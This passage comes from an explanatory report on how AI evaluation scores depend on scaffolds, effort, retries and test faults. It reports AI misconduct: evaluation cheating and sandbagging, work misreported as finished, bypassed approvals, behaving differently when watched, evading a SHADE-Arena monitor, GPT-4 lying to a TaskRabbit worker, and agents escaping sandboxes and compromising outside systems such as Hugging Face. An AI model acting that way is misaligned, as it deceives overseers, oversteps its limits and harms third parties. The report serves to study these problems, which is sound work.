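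The refusal rate also depends on the tester's software. LatchBio, a biology software company, reports in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark with a scaffold called Pi, but only 16.8% with Claude Code. It also found that Opus 5 refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi on all the benchmarks that did not concern biosecurity. Two biologists who use the same model for the same work could therefore see very different refusal rates if they use different scaffolds.

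The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests on Fable 5, because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have put the foundation's private questions on Anthropic's servers.

### Effort, computing budget and hardware

Comparisons between testers usually involve several differences at once. Experiments that change one condition are better for finding out which settings matter.

Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels and found that its index score rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at maximum, where it wrote 11 times as much text. The second-highest setting scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at maximum, so a user can get close to the published score for about 28% less.

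The effect of higher effort depends on how hard the task is for the model. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 had little room to improve, scoring 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at medium, high and extra-high effort, according to Anthropic. The released o3 improved from 41% to 53% on ARC-AGI-1 between low and medium effort, even though the foundation counted as failures seven tasks that returned no result at medium effort.

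Customers may not get the effort level they choose. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, through several hosting companies. When Epoch AI accessed the model on Amazon Bedrock through the reseller OpenRouter, the effort setting did not reach the model, and it performed the same at all three levels. Other hosts cut answers off early or returned empty ones. The type of API can also affect scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer service, between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use.

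A larger token budget can also raise scores by giving the model room to continue its work. For example, Mythos 5 scored 84% on ProgramBench after one episode of up to a million tokens and 93% after five such episodes. A customer who stops after the first million tokens should expect the lower score.

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model, with the same scaffold, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. The model scored six points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score was within the noise. Beyond that, the model could solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as by installing large software packages.

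On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, because the tasks need less memory. Anthropic recommended being skeptical of leaderboard differences of less than three points unless the test setups are known to match. The 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is only just above that threshold, although Anthropic ran both models on the same setup.

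### Several attempts at one task

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets and which of them count. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task in 30% of tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 83% in five tries (1 − 0.7^5) and 97% in ten. Its chance of succeeding on all five tries is only about 0.2% (0.3^5). A developer could truthfully report any of these numbers for the same model and task.

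The calculation works for a single task but can be badly wrong for a benchmark average. An average of 30% could come from a model that solves every task 30% of the time, or from one that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others. Repeated tries would help the first model a great deal but wouldn't help the second.

Real models are usually somewhere in between, and the Toolathlon results that Anthropic published are close to the second case. Mythos 5 averaged 61.7% over three attempts at each task. If every task had that chance of success, the model would have solved 94% of them at least once and 23% on all three attempts. It actually solved 72 of the 108 tasks (67%) at least once and 58% on all three attempts. For work like this, a user who retries a failed task will usually see it fail again.

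Extra attempts also help much less when the user can't tell which one succeeded. A programmer with good automated tests can run a model five times and keep the version that passes. Someone who asks five times what a contract clause means, and gets different answers, still has to choose among them. A common solution is to take the most frequent answer, which helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

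Anthropic reports the average of five attempts rather than the best for most of its coding tests, so those scores describe what a user can expect from one try. Epoch AI considered whether developers had raised their GPQA scores by taking the most frequent of many answers, and found no evidence that they had.

### Scaffolds and teams of agents

Studies disagree about how much scaffolds matter. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test. BestHub's *How Harness Design Alters Coding Agent Scores* describes an experiment with five scaffolds in which GLM 5.1 scored from 60.9% to 73.4%, and the smaller Qwen 3.6-flash from 38.6% to 66.0%.

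But Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller differences in success. They ran two models on three open-source scaffolds, using 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Pass rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A customer whose scaffold uses more tokens may therefore get the published score but pay much more for it.

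METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the tools that their developers had built for them. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. Neither model did better than with METR's default scaffolds, one of which is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

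These findings are easier to reconcile if scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Epoch AI reached that conclusion, and the SWE-bench Pro results from the Center for AI Safety also suggest it. Moving from the plain scaffold to Codex added about 4 points for GPT-5.4 but 12 for the mini version and 15 for nano. A strong model can probably work around poor tools. But the pattern has exceptions. The Center found a difference of 25 points for GPT-5, while METR found that the same model did no better in Codex.

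A tight context limit also increases the scaffold's effect. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only how the scaffold handled the record of earlier work. The improved scaffold shortened old tool results as the context window filled up, and intervened when the model repeated itself or got stuck. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. But the context window was only 20,480 tokens, about 2% of what Fable 5 accepts, and someone with a larger limit would probably gain less.

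Having several copies of a model work together can also improve results. On BrowseComp, which tests how well an agent finds obscure facts on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% when a lead agent could delegate work to others. The same change raised the older Opus 4.8 from 84.3% to 88.5%, slightly above Mythos 5 alone. A customer might therefore gain as much from changing the scaffold as from upgrading the model.

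Teams of agents usually use more computation than a single agent, which makes it difficult to tell whether the teamwork itself helps. One of Anthropic's comparisons partly separates the two effects by keeping the total token limit the same. A team of ten agents, each limited to a million tokens, scored 4.2 points higher on BrowseComp than a single agent limited to ten million, and finished 2.7 times as fast. Dividing the work probably helped the score, although the team may have used more of its allowance than the single agent did.

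On ProgramBench, five agents scored 7.9 points higher than one, but each had its own budget of a million tokens. A single agent working through five episodes gained about 9 points. Most of the improvement on this test therefore probably comes from the larger budget, and the team's advantage is that it finishes sooner.

Few customers will set up ten agents to answer an ordinary question. On the easier BrowseComp problems, the team was typically slower than one agent because the agents spent time coordinating. The multi-agent score is most relevant to companies with difficult research tasks and the money to pay for them.

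### Tests that understate a model

Because scores depend on test conditions, users can also get more from a model than its system card reports. The developer may have used a poor scaffold, set a limit too low or made a mistake. Anthropic found that it had been underreporting Mythos Preview's score on OSWorld-Verified, the test of computer use, because the zoom tool had a bug and the limit of 16,000 tokens per turn was too low. A customer with a working zoom tool could have done better than the published score.

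Outside testers sometimes get higher scores from a model than its developer does. Surge AI, a data company, wrote GDP.pdf, which tests how well models answer questions about long professional documents, and reported that Fable 5 fully met the requirements on 29.8% of tasks. Anthropic ran the test on its own scaffold but could not reproduce Surge AI's numbers and got lower scores. The headline score also came from a test without tools. In Anthropic's runs, giving Mythos 5 a set of programming tools and a way to crop images raised the share of grading criteria it met from 72.7% to 87.6%. Many businesses would routinely provide such tools.

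Better elicitation would not necessarily help every user, because a model can pass a benchmark without producing useful work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests and would have rejected much of it. METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on the models, which might do better with more elicitation or human feedback. A lenient grader can raise a score even as a low test limit reduces it.

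Underestimates matter more for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's SHADE-Arena test measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic then used an automated search to find a better prompt, which raised the success rate to 9.2%. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of success) raised the rate by less and made the model decline the side task more often. Anthropic concluded that the original result had underestimated the ability. An attacker with the model's weights could try both methods and spend longer on them than Anthropic did.

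A test can also be too easy to find a model's limit. METR told Anthropic that its tasks could not establish an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do in AI research, and that it would need harder ones. METR had to rely partly on other information, including some from Anthropic, to judge that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a METR researcher said that the true time horizon of the earlier Opus 4.6 was also beyond what METR could measure accurately.

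Finally, a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognized a test of dangerous abilities, it could underperform to avoid the stronger safeguards that a high score would bring. The resulting score would look the same as one caused by real inability. Sandbagging can only lower a score, so the possibility of it is a reason to treat scores on such tests as lower bounds, provided the tests are secure against cheating.

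Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts from its tests of AI research, biology and cybersecurity skills. Mythos Preview graded each one for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort, and a researcher read the nine it marked as suspicious. In six, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing but then attempted the task. In two others, its reasoning indicated that it would put less than full effort into a sensitive part of the task. The ninth was harmless because the model had only declined to use an unfair trick to improve its score.

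Anthropic found no concerning cases in the final Mythos 5, but most of the transcripts came from the helpful-only version. The check also relied on another Claude model to detect signs in the transcripts, so it could catch a model that wrote about holding back but would probably miss one that gave a slightly worse answer without a visible reason.

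## What scores on agentic evaluations show

In an agentic evaluation, a model may take hundreds of steps before anyone scores the result. The testers decide what to give the model at the start, what counts as success and how many attempts to run, and the model may pass in a way they didn't foresee. Two readers can therefore accept the same score and still disagree about what a customer or an attacker could do with the deployed model.

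### What a score counts

The definition of success can greatly change a result. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5 caused at least a crash on 80.0% of targets but earned the top grade, for taking control of what the program does next, on only 13 of about 830 (about 1.6%). The crash rate is useful to a software maintainer, who wants to fix every crash, but an attacker needs something closer to the top-grade result.

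Scores also depend on how much of the work the testers do for the model. In the Firefox test, Anthropic supplied crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found, so Mythos 5's high success rate doesn't show how often it would have found them itself.

A model can also have a low average score because it stops early. When tested on speeding up the training of a small language model, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speedup, compared with 51-fold for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The average is a fair guide to what customers would get by default, but those who told the model to keep going might get a much larger speedup.

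Test environments are usually simpler than real ones. The security company Irregular tries to reduce the difference by using real systems in its FrontierCyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and that neither model solved any in the hardest group. Astra would seem much closer to mastering this work if judged by its 100% score on ExploitBench, where the model receives the patch for a known flaw.

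### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from a given starting point. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model has to steal data from a protected database inside a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. The model explores the network, steals login details, moves between machines and works out how compiled software functions. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and the scaffold condenses earlier work so the model can continue.

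AISI gave Anthropic its results on three ranges for the Mythos 5 card. The table compares them with Claude Mythos Preview's results, including figures from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

| Range | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a company network | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life, a similar network with basic defenses | Not solved, reached step 21 of 23 | Not solved, slightly more steps on average |
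| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Not solved | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI concluded that Mythos 5, like Mythos Preview, can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. The results support this conclusion reasonably well, but it is narrower than a claim that Mythos 5 can hack companies.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate closely. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

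[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Six successes in 10 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83% for the success rate, assuming that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. GPT-5.5 solved the same cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts, for an interval of about 11% to 60%. If the two models were equally capable, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points on either side would take roughly 90 attempts, which would be expensive at up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

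The uncertainty matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. Even at the bottom of the interval, five independent attempts would give about an 84% chance of at least one success. But in a real company, a failed attempt might alert the security team and make the next one harder. The cyber ranges can't measure this effect because they have no active defenders to respond when the software records a detection. An attack that is detected can therefore score as well as one that isn't.

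AISI also plants the weaknesses in its cyber ranges, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. These are common in practice, but planting them guarantees a route to the target. A real network may have no such route, or several that the designers of a range would never think of. AISI gives the agent its starting point and objective, so the ranges don't test whether a model could choose a victim or break in from outside.

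Doing Life is somewhat more realistic. Every machine has antivirus software, older network protocols are disabled, and the network accepts only cryptographically signed traffic. Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other model, but Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. AISI took the result as further evidence that models can follow a planted attack path through a small network with basic protections if nobody responds to the attack.

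Results on the Cooling Tower range show that a failed evaluation can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed the range in April, but AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, a newer checkpoint of the same model had solved the range in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 did not solve it. It completed two milestones involving industrial equipment but none of the other five, and AISI drew no strong conclusion from this. If Mythos 5 also had ten attempts, the difference between three successes and none could easily be due to chance.

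The finished Mythos 5 could do better or worse than the early checkpoints AISI tested. The results are also little evidence of what ordinary users could do with Fable 5 with its classifiers in place.

### Faulty tests and agents that cheat

Even a score from many runs can be wrong if the test has a fault. In June 2026, Anthropic found that it had been running its test of language-model training on whatever type of processor was available, although the processor affects the measured speedup. It fixed the processor type and retested its recent models. Mythos Preview's measured speedup rose from 42-fold to 61-fold and Opus 4.6's from 30-fold to 31-fold, so Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was far larger than the published figures had suggested.

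A test can also be impossible to pass. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that no legitimate solution existed, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems instead. If testers overlook a fault like this, they may record a failure that doesn't reflect the model's ability.

Cheating on an evaluation tends to make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut or workaround that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In AISI's cyber tasks, which require finding a hidden string of characters, models have tried to cheat by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer.

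All five models in AISI's analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

These rates count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, so they don't show how much a score was inflated. They also probably miss some cases, because AISI used a language model to search the records of the runs. When asked directly, the models did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

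AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results. Manual review can still miss cheating that reviewers don't recognize. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has encouraged other evaluators to search their transcripts for cheating and share what they find.

Cheating made one measurement almost useless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it can complete half the time, and calculated it in three ways. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

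| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

None of the three methods for scoring Sol's cheating attempts is satisfactory. Counting them as failures may underestimate Sol, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and would make Sol look too capable if it cheated mainly on tasks it found hard.

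METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That figure is probably the most relevant to a customer, since a program that only appears to work is a failure. Someone assessing the model's potential danger has more reason to worry about the higher figures.

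Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios that give agents a chance to cheat. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

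The difference between the highest and lowest rates is too large to dismiss, but the differences near the top are less informative. The 25 scenarios are weighted equally, so a model that always cheated in just one would score 4%. The gap between Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but this doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia's models, which had among the highest cheating rates.

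CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in October, produced much higher cheating rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, but two months later OpenAI had the best model on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime, so the new model, the different test or both could explain the change.

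Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. METR also believes the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. A company that gives its agents clear instructions might therefore see less cheating than these tests found, while one that gives them only a target might see more.

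### How test results become threshold decisions

Developers have to use this uncertain evidence to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's rules, a model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

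Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold in either way. Its main evidence on replacement was that its own staff, who had used the model extensively before release, did not think it was close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones.

Anthropic looked for mistakes in a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model, using Claude to identify and group them. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. For example, when an engineer asked it to monitor a software release, the model reported "no error signal at all" after checking for only one type of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

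Such examples are helpful because they show how the model fails in real work. The counts are harder to interpret, since 41 out of 886 is under 5% and Anthropic did not search a similar sample of its engineers' work. The sample probably also contains few tasks that staff thought were beyond the model, because people tend not to assign it those.

To judge whether AI was speeding up AI research, Anthropic relied partly on the trend in an index that combines many benchmark results. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on this index, and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9. Both scores are above the line fitted to earlier models, by similar amounts. Anthropic reasoned that if AI were speeding up the research, Mythos 5 would be further above the line than Mythos Preview.

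This is some evidence against a runaway acceleration, but two models are not much to base a trend on, and the 95% intervals for their scores, 157.3 to 165.4 and 156.2 to 162.8, overlap considerably. Anthropic has other measures of how much AI speeds up its research but keeps most of them private for competitive reasons. It says they show a meaningful acceleration, well short of a doubling.

A skeptic could fairly say that Anthropic's assessment presents judgment as measurement. The staff who judged the model work for the company that wanted to release it, and outsiders can't check their experience or the private measures. Index scores with decimal places may also make the decision look more exact than it is. In the body of the card, Anthropic says staff experience was the most significant factor. But in the executive summary, it states that the model is well below the level of the company's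 engineers and on the expected trend, without giving the basis for the first claim.

Anthropic replies that its fixed tests no longer help with the decision because models score too close to the top. Mythos 5 passed the highest human-based threshold on all but one of its automated research tasks. On one task, it made a piece of code run 431 times as fast; a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of human effort. The exception was writing a compiler, where it passed 85.3% of the complex tests, short of the 90% threshold.

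Anthropic designed these tasks to rule out dangerous ability. A model that fails them probably can't automate research, but one that passes may still lack the judgment to choose a worthwhile project or notice a misleading result. Anthropic therefore had no fixed test that could settle whether a model can automate research. That was a good reason to rely on its own judgment, which is still hard to check.

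AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter cyber tasks, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit.

### METR's role

An outside evaluator can make such decisions more credible. METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR thought it unlikely that the model could automate research projects lasting several weeks. It called its evaluation preliminary, and wanted more time, tests and information from Anthropic to be more confident.

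METR also had to use judgment for GPT-5.6 Sol. It rejected all three of its own estimates but still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on figures from the model's own developer.

OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post because it contained confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result and was free to publish the parts based on public information. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

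According to Anthropic's September card, METR's work on the next Claude models was again consistent with Anthropic's assessment of their research ability. In the card, Anthropic also raised its rating of the separate risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, so this rating, too, did not follow automatically from a benchmark score.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

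All of these inferences assume that a model behaves much the same in a test as it does in use. Mythos 5's behavior sometimes cast doubt on this. In one test, it saw that a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behavior for the evaluation would be. It decided to alert someone but not to intervene itself.

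Models don't always write down such suspicions, so Anthropic measured them in three other ways. The first uses probes on the model's activations. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for pairs of prompts, such as one that describes an AI being tested and one that describes an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction associated with testing, and the probe measures how strongly the model's activations on a transcript point that way.

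The second method uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into written descriptions. Anthropic applied it to 300 tokens from each transcript and counted how many descriptions mentioned a test. The descriptions can contain invented details, so a single one is weak evidence. Finally, Anthropic asked the model after each conversation how likely the conversation was to have been a test. The question itself may prompt a suspicion the model didn't have before.

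All three methods found high rates of evaluation awareness in Anthropic's audit of the model's behavior. Test scenarios based on real coding sessions produced the least awareness. They scored about the same as genuine internal use on the probes, but markedly higher on the other two methods. The three measures were only weakly correlated, so a single figure for evaluation awareness would be misleading.

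Testers can also unintentionally reveal who they are. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent in a supposedly isolated test environment worked out AISI's name, part of its research timeline and the identity of a human operator.

### From behavior in tests to behavior in use

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of test runs and a share d of real uses. If it misbehaves at rate s when suspicious and rate u when not, then

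misbehavior in use − misbehavior in tests = (a − d) × (u − s)

For example, if the model is suspicious in 40% of tests but only 5% of real uses, and misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 3% when not, it would misbehave in 2.2% of tests and 2.9% of real uses. The gap disappears if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion has no effect on its behavior. The formula also assumes that the situations are otherwise alike, but they often aren't, because the strangest test scenarios arouse the most suspicion.

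Anthropic tried to measure how Mythos 5's suspicion of being tested affected its behavior by suppressing the related activations in 200 audit scenarios. The clearest result came from suppressing an activation direction based on descriptions of agents that act differently when watched. Mythos 5 then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, particularly by accepting authorization it couldn't verify and bypassing approval steps. It often still noted the problem in its reasoning but went ahead.

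The experiment suggests that the audit makes the model look a little better behaved than it is. But suppressing some unrelated directions, such as one based on sentences about trains, changed misbehavior by similar or smaller amounts. Part of the increase in misbehavior may therefore come from disturbing the model's activations, regardless of which direction is suppressed.

During training on some coding tasks, Anthropic found internal signs that a version of Mythos 5 was aware a grader would score its work. These signs were much rarer in real use within Anthropic. When Anthropic suppressed them in training tasks, the model less often announced that it was following instructions or drew attention to its good conduct. The effects were mostly superficial, and Anthropic warns that the final model may differ from the version it studied.

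The main worry about capability scores is sandbagging. The testing organization Apollo Research found signs that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what one sandbagging test was for. However, the news site Forkast reports that in about 70% of those samples the model was completely wrong about what the test measured. A model that guesses wrong may still get an unrepresentative score, but it is less likely to hide the ability the testers are looking for.

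Anthropic is fairly confident that it would have noticed major problems with Mythos 5, partly because earlier Claude models behaved in use much as its tests had predicted. It is less sure about rare situations with very high stakes. A real situation of that kind might seem so unlikely that the model would treat it as a possible test too, in which case its behavior in tests would be a fair guide to its behavior in use. Anthropic can't yet check this because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

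## Incidents during agentic tests and how they were read

Some of the best-known claims about AI agents come from single episodes during tests. These episodes spread further than average scores because they include vivid details, such as a lie to a worker or an email to a researcher in a park. People who repeat them often leave out what the testers asked for, which safeguards they had switched off, and how much of the work a person did.

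### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes how the model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The person worked through TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, and asked half-jokingly whether the client was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

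The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could make money and set up copies of itself. It put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to other copies.

According to ARC's fuller account, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and, because the model could not use a web browser, carried out its steps on the site and passed the replies back. The model came up with the excuse about poor eyesight on its own. In 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticized the card and the press coverage for making GPT-4 seem far more independent than it had been.

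Accounts that end with the lie also omit ARC's main result, which was that in preliminary tests GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gaining resources without help.

The episode only partly applies to the released product. ARC did not test the final version, which could process longer texts. ChatGPT subscribers got a chat window without ARC's loop, so the model could not have contacted a worker for them. But a developer with API access could have built a similar loop, and for that developer it was relevant that the model might lie to finish a task.

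### Mythos Preview and the sandbox

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which Anthropic gave an earlier version of the model a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to reach only a few chosen services. A simulated user told the model to try to get out and to find a way to message the researcher in charge.

The model gained broad internet access, which the researcher learned from an unexpected email. Without being told to, the model then posted details of its method on several public but hard-to-find websites.

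A headline saying that an AI broke out and emailed its tester would be accurate, but the simulated user had requested both of those actions, and the headline would omit the one action that nobody had requested. The word "escape" can also overstate what happened. The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model and held its weights, and the model did not show that it could reach the weights or Anthropic's internal systems.

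Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that outside testers found the model very good at escaping sandboxes with known flaws or configuration errors. In a harder test with an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox, the model found no new way out.

The unrequested posting was part of a wider pattern. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model published internal material against the user's wishes. Anthropic's automated audit had not clearly shown how severe such behavior could be, because it imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly.

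Anthropic believed that later training had greatly improved the final model, though it still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake. Mythos Preview was available to security partners but not to the public, and Anthropic urged those partners to keep it away from settings where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running ExploitGym, an academic test in which a model attacks vulnerable software to obtain a hidden string called a flag. Hugging Face was not an assigned target.

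Unlike Mythos Preview, OpenAI's agents left the test environment without being told to. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts the incident with three that Anthropic disclosed on July 30. In those three, Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a mistake in the test environment, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get it.

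Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* criticized OpenAI's account of the incident, saying the company seemed about as interested in promoting its models' abilities as in telling the public what it needed to know.

OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, it believed the safeguards in its deployed product at the time would have prevented the incident. This is plausible, since those safeguards target exactly this kind of activity. But retrospective testing is better at showing that a safeguard would have caught the recorded actions than what a persistent agent would have tried next.

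OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the break-in. It was easy to connect the two because the pause covered part of Astra's training.

### The decoy test

OpenAI then built a test to see whether its models would do something similar. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the flag in a service belonging to the surrounding test system. Reaching this decoy took roughly as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. A well-behaved model should leave the decoy alone, however often it fails at the assigned task.

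OpenAI announced on September 1 that GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the forbidden targets in 56% of runs and that Astra never did. The system card, published two days later, gave 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, a negligible difference. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of runs, which shows how hard the problems were.

The 56% figure comes from tests in which OpenAI chose tasks that were nearly or completely impossible and placed a tempting target beside them. The models ran in a simulated environment with safeguards that could observe but not intervene. The figure is therefore not the share of Sol's security work in which it attacks a third party, and OpenAI warned in both documents that the results do not describe normal production use.

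Astra's zero needs similar care. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on decoys of this kind, although its training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that the lesson carried over. But a rate of zero in a sample is compatible with a small true rate. If a model does something in none of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly

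3 ÷ n

so 300 clean runs would still allow a rate of about 1%. The test also covered only two planted services. In another test, in which models met ordinary barriers such as a refusal of access, Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. That test mostly involved low stakes, but it shows that Astra had not learned to respect every restriction.

### The AI Security Institute's July test

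Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, problems began in another test, described in the *Incident Report* from the UK's AISI. The report covers 122 runs in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data in simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone.

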